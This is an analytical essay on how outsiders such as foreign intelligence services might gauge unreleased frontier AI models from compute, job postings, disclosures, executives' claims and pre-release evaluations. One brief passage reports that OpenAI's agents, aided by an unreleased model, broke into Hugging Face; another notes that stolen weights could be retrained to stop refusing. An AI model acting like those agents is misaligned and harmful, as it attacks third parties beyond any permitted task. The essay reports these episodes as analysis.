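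Researchers who want to verify future AI treaties have tested how well instruments can detect this difference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200, which required a probe at the chip, and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated readings from a meter for a whole facility. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided that the operator did not try to hide them.

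Both results depend on an instrument at the site, which an inspector might have under a treaty but a foreign analyst working from satellite images and permits would not. Cooling equipment looks the same in a satellite image whether the chips are training models or serving them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that classifying chips' activity from power use would probably be difficult even for inspectors if a state was trying to deceive them. The newer experiments are more encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that the facility-wide method works on a real data centre.

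Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. A developer that made its biggest gains this way could be training an important model while its power use partly resembled that of a busy chatbot. Even an observer who recognized every training run would not know what the developer was training. CIGRE points out that even the owner of a data centre may not know the size of a customer's model.

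### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

For years, the best models were usually those trained with the most compute. OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its chips. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages of training, called post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch estimates that this let them cut pretraining compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million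 of the new post-training performs as well as one that cost about $200 million to pretrain. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, which it released as GPT-5 in August 2025.

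GPT-5, the smaller model, was clearly better than GPT-4.5 on standard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scored 2.65. The best available models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-5's lead equalled about a year of progress, although it came out only six months later. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5. The benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning, which the new training improved most, so the gap may be smaller in other kinds of work.

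A foreign intelligence service that ranked OpenAI's models by training compute in the first half of 2025 would have chosen GPT-4.5. A service with good post-training methods might have been satisfied with it as a base for further training. But if the service wanted to use the model as it was, the ranking would have led it to pick a model not worth stealing and later to overlook one that was.

GPT-5 may have been an exception. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the new methods, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Total spending on research compute had continued to grow, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was a similar case to GPT-4.5, since it used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly outperforming competitors' best models.

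### How fast training methods improve

Developers constantly find better algorithms and data that let them reach the same capability with less compute, and GPT-5 is a large example. To estimate a model's capability from its compute, an outsider therefore needs to know how good the developer's methods are. Published estimates of how fast methods improve differ by a factor of twenty.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on language models from 2012 to 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite it when they argue that training methods deserve protection. Ho's later paper, which introduced the capability scale, estimates about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times. In a newsletter on the disagreement,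 a writer at Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times.

| Source | Improvement per year | What the estimate covers | Chips needed a year later to match 100,000 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others' 2024 paper | About 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 33,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6× (range 1–50×) | Models at the frontier of capability | 17,000 |
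| Epoch AI newsletter | About 10× (range 2–50×) | All training, including post-training | 10,000 |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 1,700–6,300 |

The last column assumes the same kind of chip, the same utilization and a run of the same length.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. MIRI measured the resources later developers would need to match a capability another developer had already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, because they can copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, which the threefold figure excludes.

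The statistics are fragile too. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and on the quality of its methods, *b*:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

They estimated *k*, the benefit of extra compute, from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared the same methods and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

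$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Using only the Llama 2 family would have given about 4, and using only Llama 3.1 about 20. MIRI's range also comes from a choice of method. Measuring the rate separately at many levels of capability gave a median of 16 and, with the author's own weights, an average of 60.

Some of this progress may actually be due to growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits increase with the size of the training run. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. If this is right, small developers gain much less from new methods than large ones do. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates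 to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch suggests in its newsletter that better training data also explains much of the improvement.

When a service compares two developers on the same day, the difference between their methods matters more than the average rate of improvement. If one company's methods are a year ahead of its rival's and the sixfold estimate is right, it could get from 100,000 chips what the rival gets from 600,000. That advantage is about as large as the whole range of uncertainty in the worked example, and it doesn't show up in permits or satellite images.

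### Which companies, and roughly when

Compute estimates are more useful for ruling companies out than for choosing among the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five American developers each used between about 600,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The imaginary run on 100,000 H100s would have taken between 6% and 16% of each developer's compute. Any of the five could have trained such a model, or several at once, while a company with 5,000 chips would have needed about five years.

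The estimates aren't precise enough to show which developer had the most chips. OpenAI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million and Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.5 million. An intelligence service therefore couldn't use these estimates to find the best unreleased model, even if the developer with the most chips had it.

Ruling companies out can also go wrong, as it did for the many people surprised by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case of the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see a Chinese stockpile of chips for ordinary cloud services and take it for a surge in AI development. The risk of this mistake is one of several reasons experts disagree about how well rival states can watch each other.

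Construction gives early warning of when a developer will be able to train a larger model. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and during that time permits and satellite images show roughly how much power the site will have. Installing the chips takes weeks or months more, and a large training run then takes several months. An analyst could probably predict to within about half a year when a company would have the hardware for a larger model, if construction stayed on schedule. Construction is sometimes delayed, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

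A company may be able to train a larger model long before it has a better one. Epoch thinks that the main training run for GPT-4.5 began in May 2024 and ended in September, five months before OpenAI released the model. An intelligence service that used the data centre's opening to date the run correctly would have learned that OpenAI probably had a very large new model, but not that smaller reasoning models would soon outperform it.

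Developers therefore have little reason to keep their total capacity secret. Outsiders can estimate much of it anyway, and OpenAI's published figures mainly confirmed that it was able to train frontier models. A company would reveal far more by announcing that it had dedicated one cluster to a single training run for five months, because outsiders otherwise have to guess the run's size and length.

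## What hiring, publishing and executives' statements show

A developer's chips and buildings show what it could train, while its job advertisements, papers and executives' public remarks can help an outsider learn what it is trying to train. An intelligence service can study this material from its own country without risk. But developers produce it for applicants, customers, investors and regulators, and they can leave out whatever they like.

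### Job advertisements and staff moves

Economists use job postings to measure AI activity inside companies because they can rarely observe it directly. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses data from Lightcast, which collects nearly all online job postings in the United States. The paper excludes postings by staffing companies and counts how often the rest mention generative AI, either as a required skill or as part of the work. By industry, the results match well with mentions of generative AI in companies' earnings calls, which the paper uses as a check.

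Such postings are still rare in the wider economy. The firms in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) advertised about 334 jobs a month on average, and expected applicants to use AI tools in only about eight of them (2.3%). *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) measures a firm's AI capability partly by its share of AI-related postings, the AI assets in its accounts and how often it mentions AI.

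Counts like these can distinguish a bank that is investing in AI from the many that aren't. They don't help compare AI developers, since nearly all of a developer's technical jobs involve AI. For that comparison, an analyst has to read the requirements listed in the postings.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Within a year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 chip design openings were 3% of its total, so it had roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

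Both companies had fast-growing revenue and needed people to sell to new customers, and a developer can fill a research post by approaching someone it already knows. The small research share therefore doesn't mean that research mattered less to them.

The postings revealed most about new kinds of product. Fifteen of OpenAI's openings were for work on a consumer device, and their descriptions suggested that it was portable and battery-powered, with a camera and its own AI chip. OpenAI hadn't put any such device on sale.

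Job postings revealed much less about new models. The best clue concerned training environments, the simulated tasks on which developers train models by reinforcement learning. Anthropic was hiring for a team called Universes, which builds very realistic settings for long tasks that a model carries out on its own. OpenAI wanted researchers to train models through self-play and simulators. Both companies evidently wanted models that could work alone for longer, but this was already well known. The postings would also have read much the same whether the training was going well or badly, since a team may need engineers in either case.

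For this reason, hiring shows a company's direction far better than it shows the quality of a particular model. The first advertisement for a new project probably appears many months before the result, because the company has to fill the post and the recruit has to do some work before a model improves. The timing of advertisements for an established team means little. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none.

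American analysts face the same limits when they look at China. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined six companies in June 2026. One ByteDance posting asked for experience with Nvidia's software, so the company was still using Nvidia chips to run its models. Another gave preference to people who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Z.AI boasted in a posting that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. But the postings didn't show how many chips of either kind the companies had. They also didn't mention renting chips abroad, which American officials would most like to know about because it can get around export controls.

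Job ads for safety staff don't necessarily show that a company's next model will be dangerously capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* describes openings for analysts who would stop people from using Claude to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service could take these openings as a sign of such a model, but Anthropic might equally need the analysts for models it already sells, or want them in place well before a model makes them necessary.

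Staff moves between companies show what employees think of their employers. A steady flow in one direction deserves some attention, because researchers who have used an unreleased model know more about it than any outsider. Fortune (2025) reported on a study by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way. Anthropic went on to do well. In September 2026 Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominated the frontier.

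That is only one case, and people also move for money, for shares in a growing company or because they dislike their boss. Fortune lists very high pay and strict noncompete agreements among the methods companies use to keep researchers, so a researcher's decision to stay may be weak evidence of what they think of the next model.

Someone who resigns in protest gives up more than someone who simply changes jobs, so the resignation is more believable. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 helped bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream, according to Alberto. But even a sincere resignation may be about an existing model, a planned one, or the way the company is run.

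### What developers no longer publish

Hiring news would be more useful to an outsider who knew which team was building which model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only three of the 13 companies it examined had disclosed how they organized the staff behind their main model. The three were AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, none of which is a frontier developer.

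The index scores each company on 100 questions about what it makes public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Nine questions concern the chips and energy used to build the model, and four concern the model itself, including its size, structure and the models it derives from.

| Company | Change in overall score since 2024 | Chips and energy disclosed | Facts about the model disclosed |
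|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −14 | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | −5 | 0% | 25% |
| Google | −6 | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | New in 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Meta | −29 | 22% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | New in 2025 | 44% | 75% |

Only two companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed the training compute of their main model. According to Wan and colleagues, developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute. About half of the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier years.

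The drop in the average score overstates how much more secretive companies became. The 2025 edition replaced many questions and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Only seven companies submitted a report about themselves, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that do tend to score higher. Some companies did become more secretive, though, withholding facts they had previously published.

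One of these was AI21 Labs, a small Israeli developer, which reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025. This silence was little evidence of a secret frontier model, because the 2024 figure was less than a sixteenth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-4o. Someone looking for a sudden silence, as Flyorov did in 1942, might still have noticed it.

A simple calculation shows how silence loses its value. Suppose that one developer in ten has found an exceptional method, and that such a developer keeps quiet 95% of the time. If only 20% of the others keep quiet, an analyst who notices a silence should raise his estimate from 10% to about 35%:

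$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 0.35$$

If 90% of the others also keep quiet, the same silence raises the probability only to about 10.5%. The numbers are invented, but AI has clearly moved from something like the first situation towards the second.

Companies also have reasons to say nothing that are unrelated to how good their models are. Wan and colleagues mention that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that competition discourages them from describing their chips. Even a company that suddenly stops publishing on one method may have abandoned it, turned it into a product or lost the people who wrote the papers.

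A company's silence reveals more when the company publishes most of a document and removes one part. In late 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

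Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could conclude that Anthropic believed it had methods worth copying, but they still didn't know what the methods were or which models benefited from them.

The published part also contained a small clue about unreleased models. Anthropic had reported in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained the difference by saying it had included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. A reader could infer that those models were good enough to raise the average.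 The inference is weak because METR's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes Anthropic's figure. It also applies to several models together, not to any one of them.

OpenAI gave away a more precise detail in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a long account of how its researchers use AI. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. If *A* is Astra's original allocation and *O* is everyone else's,

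$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \quad\text{so}\quad O \approx 2.9A$$

Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of these chips. This split between models, which satellite images can't show, can be worked out from three harmless-looking percentages that OpenAI published about three weeks after the week in question. A company that published similar figures for a model it hadn't yet named would reveal which project it cared about most, but not whether the project was succeeding.

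### Executives' claims and what happened next

Executives talk about unreleased models more freely than their companies write about them, and enough time has passed to check some of their claims. The table includes company announcements as well as personal remarks.

| Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic will release Claude 3.5 Opus later in the year | Anthropic never released it |
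| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training, beats leading rivals on several tests | Meta never released it |
| October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal, by its own measurements |
| October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |
| August 2026 | AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" | METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators |
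| September 2026 | AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer | METR estimated about twice the earlier rate at Anthropic |

When Meta announced Behemoth, it claimed that the model outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, and Mark Zuckerberg called it the highest-performing base model in the world. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. A foreign service that believed Zuckerberg would have wrongly flagged Behemoth as worth stealing. Behemoth's enormous training compute would have seemed to support his claim, but it was hardly independent evidence, since Meta probably promoted the model partly because of its size.

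Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic promised but didn't release, is a harder case because a model that stays inside the company may have failed or may be too useful to sell. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished training Opus, that it performed well, and that the company was using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The following month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that any larger model had played a part in training Sonnet. Outsiders couldn't tell from this evidence whether Opus was worth anything.

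A disappointing launch can mislead too. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Many users were unimpressed, and OpenAI quickly brought back the older GPT-4o for paying customers who missed it. Yet GPT-5 was about a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on standard tests. The promotion had raised expectations beyond what even a very good model could meet, so an analyst who judged GPT-5 by the reaction would have underrated it.

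OpenAI's prediction about the research intern is the best example of a claim that outsiders could have used. Altman gave both deadlines in a livestream in late October 2025, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the prediction, a writer at The Information was struck by how specific it was. Anyone who took it seriously had about ten months' notice that OpenAI expected its internal systems to become much better at research.

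Whether OpenAI met the goal depends on the definition of an intern. OpenAI defines it as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working 3.1 workdays for every workday a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also admits that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help at least once. The claim is defensible because human interns need help too, but OpenAI chose the definition and measured the results itself.

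The goal described what OpenAI's research systems should be able to do by a certain month, but not which model would do it. A service would have known roughly when to look more closely at OpenAI, but would have needed other evidence to single out a model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors, but he gave no figure. METR's researchers, who were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't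 the cause.

This broadly supports Amodei. It doesn't show whether the change began in the summer, because METR compared the period since October 2025 with the one before. METR also cautions that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. The public also can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed.

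Still, Amodei came closer than some careful outsiders. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi argues that people inside the companies had already been loudly saying what their private information implied, so nobody should have needed METR's report to believe them.

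A company can also understate its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number. A company has a reason to delay reporting a higher figure if that figure would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards under its own policy.

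### Motives, and claims that cost something

Most of an executive's possible motives would lead him to describe AI as powerful and fast-improving. He might want to attract investors or researchers, he might want regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford, or he might be afraid of AI. An executive who only needs money can therefore say the same things as one with an exceptional model.

Amodei's essay shows how hard the motives are to separate. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible stock market listing. According to Alberto, readings of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy ahead of the listing to a warning that didn't go nearly far enough. Quartz earlier described another of his essays as partly a positioning statement. Amodei writes that people accuse Anthropic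 of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

Executives' statements can still be informative despite their motives. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal can be believable when it is easier for an honest person to send than for a dishonest one. His example was education, from which an employer can learn something about an applicant if able people find it easier to get. An executive's statement can inform outsiders in the same way if the executive would suffer for getting it wrong. A dated prediction meets this condition to some degree because everyone can see whether it comes true, whereas an executive risks nothing by saying "We have something amazing coming."

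Anthropic backed its warning by promising outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An executive who had invented the danger would risk being exposed by these evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken, which outsiders can compare with what the company does later.

The call to slow down is weaker evidence. A company in the lead might benefit if everybody slowed down together, so the call may not be the statement against interest that it appears to be.

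An action can also require less sacrifice than it seems to. For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, which seems like a large sacrifice for a company in a race. But when it restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed chips went straight to other models.

Companies' decisions to withhold a model have misled people before about how dangerous it was. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The initial decision was sincere as far as anyone can tell, and it lost the company some goodwill among researchers, but GPT-2 turned out not to be especially dangerous. A statement that hurts the speaker's own interests is good evidence that the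 speaker believes it, but the speaker may still be wrong about the model.

The most useful statements are often mundane admissions with no publicity value, such as OpenAI's figure for how often its agents need help. These indicate a limit on a system's abilities, whereas promotional claims only suggest what it might be able to do.

A foreign service also has to persuade its own government, which may have already made up its mind about American executives' motives. According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. An analyst in Beijing who believed Amodei was reporting real progress would have had to argue against that view.

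## What evaluations and results published before release show

Published test results are better evidence about an unreleased model than executives' remarks, because they tie the developer to something specific that the model did rather than to general praise. But most results appear on the day of release, when anyone can try the model. They help a foreign intelligence service recognize an unreleased model only when a developer or a government discloses them earlier, as happened several times in 2025 and 2026.

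### Who tests a model and what they publish

The developer tests a model earlier and more extensively than anyone else. It runs standard benchmarks throughout training, and before release it also tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. It usually publishes some of these results in a system card when it releases the model.

Government institutes test some models before release. The main ones are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. AI Frontiers describes CAISI's tests as voluntary and concerned with national security risks. Such institutes can give their governments findings that they never publish, and they may publish other findings late. The British institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after the launch.

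Outside evaluators such as METR usually work under confidentiality agreements. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text first.

Before a release, a few dozen or a few hundred people may know a model's scores while the public knows nothing. An early announcement gives outsiders only a sentence or two, and the detailed results come too late for them to choose a target early.

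### Astra, step by step

The best-documented early announcement concerns GPT-6 Astra. Under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets in advance the levels of dangerous capability, or capability thresholds, that trigger stronger safeguards. The highest level for hacking is Critical, which Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* summarizes as the ability, without human help, to find and exploit severe, unknown flaws in real software or to carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets.

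A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development, so OpenAI had a reason to say something before launch.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI made public | What outsiders still didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Whether Astra was really at that level, and how it compared with rivals' models |
| 18 August | It has "preliminary evidence" that Astra may be Critical | The same |
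| 1 September | Astra is Critical, with some test results | Whether independent testers would agree, and what it takes to run the model |
| 3 September | Astra itself, with a safety overview | What Astra can do without its safeguards |

OpenAI wrote in its first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had run the tests over the past few days and reached its conclusion "last night". A spy inside OpenAI could have reported that conclusion only a few hours before OpenAI published it, but could have passed on the test results, or colleagues' excitement about the model, somewhat earlier.

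The announcement named a particular model and skill, which no chip purchase or job advertisement had done. But it was weaker than it sounded, because a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability may think it likely or may only lack the tests to exclude it. Companies had used such wording as a precaution before. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stronger safeguards because it couldn't clearly rule out the need for them, and said it hadn't determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold. A cautious reader in August 2026 had to allow that Astra might be similar. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first post, still cited only preliminary evidence.

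OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ended that doubt on 1 September, reporting that the company had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could attack many well-secured systems largely on its own. OpenAI had put no earlier model at this level.

OpenAI also published results for Astra. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, OpenAI built a harder one from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws were disclosed only between June and August 2026, so Astra probably hadn't seen the answers in training.

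Both tests start from flaws that someone has already found, whereas the Critical level is largely about finding new ones. OpenAI's evidence on whether the model could find new flaws presumably came from the private benchmarks and expert assessments it also used, which outsiders had to take on trust.

A service that wanted a hacking tool now knew that Astra was probably a very good one. It knew less about Astra's lead over rivals, because Critical is a fixed threshold that another model could have crossed without any announcement. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was more capable and more efficient than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater efficiency would matter to a thief with few chips. But it can mean that a model needs fewer words to finish a task or that each word takes less computation, and only the second would make the model easier to fit on limited hardware.

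On 7 August, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available because he didn't think it wise to keep powerful models to "a chosen few". Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. From these reports, a foreign service could tell that it would be able to use Astra for ordinary work within a few weeks, but not for the hacking that had made the model interesting. It would still have a reason to steal the weights, because with them it could train the model to stop refusing.

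Along with its warning, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place. Anyone who decided on 7 August to steal Astra would have been targeting a model that was becoming harder to reach.

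The same weeks also showed how little outsiders learn about a model when its developer has no reason to discuss it. The public heard of another unreleased OpenAI model, which has no public name, only because it helped attack the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune, it played a key role when OpenAI's agents broke into the company. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

### Mathematics from models nobody could use

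Developers also announce what unreleased models have achieved, and some of these claims are easy to check. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school pupils. It scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Three former medallists marked the proofs, which OpenAI published.

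Anyone with the right training could check that the proofs were correct. OpenAI added that it had used a general model, not one built for mathematics, and that the result came from new reinforcement learning methods and letting the model think for longer. A foreign laboratory therefore learned that a model could produce long proofs and roughly which methods to pursue.

The result was a poor reason to steal that particular model. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and the Olympiad's own graders had marked its solutions. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, and claimed gold-medal performance on the same problems. The solutions had been public for months by then, which made it easier for a model to score well through deliberate or accidental exposure to them. Even so, a service that had used its only chance to steal a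 model in July would have had little advantage by the end of December, at least in mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

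A new and difficult proof written in Lean is about the best evidence of a model's ability that an outsider can hope for, because a company can't produce one by exaggerating and outsiders can check it without trusting the developer's benchmark or graders. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript.

Such a proof shows that, at a minimum, some combination of the model, its computing power and its users can produce it. The model's success rate can't be worked out from the number 722 alone, because it also depends on how many problems the model tried. The rate would be 72% if it tried 1,000 problems but only 0.7% if it tried 100,000, and in the second case somebody had to sort the good results from the bad. A model with the higher rate would be extraordinary and need little computing power to use, while a thief with few chips might get nothing from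 one with the lower rate.

A service would also have to guess how far a model's skill at mathematics extends to other tasks. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so a model that excels at it may be ordinary at running a company's network or planning an operation. But some mathematics has direct intelligence value, as the American government said publicly eight weeks later.

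### The cryptography statements

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the American standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements called post-quantum cryptography. Several of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

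On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The models had done original research that experts took seriously, but they had not broken either standard. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) cites the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers, as saying that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

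On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes for the United States, wrote that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agency judged that these discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In another statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption.

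The statements are probably compatible, though they sound contradictory. The NSA was addressing the operators of military and intelligence networks, whose secrets may have to last for decades. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit for five years is therefore a much more serious problem for those networks than for an online shopper. The NSA also attributed the "significant threat" to AI and quantum computing together, so readers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

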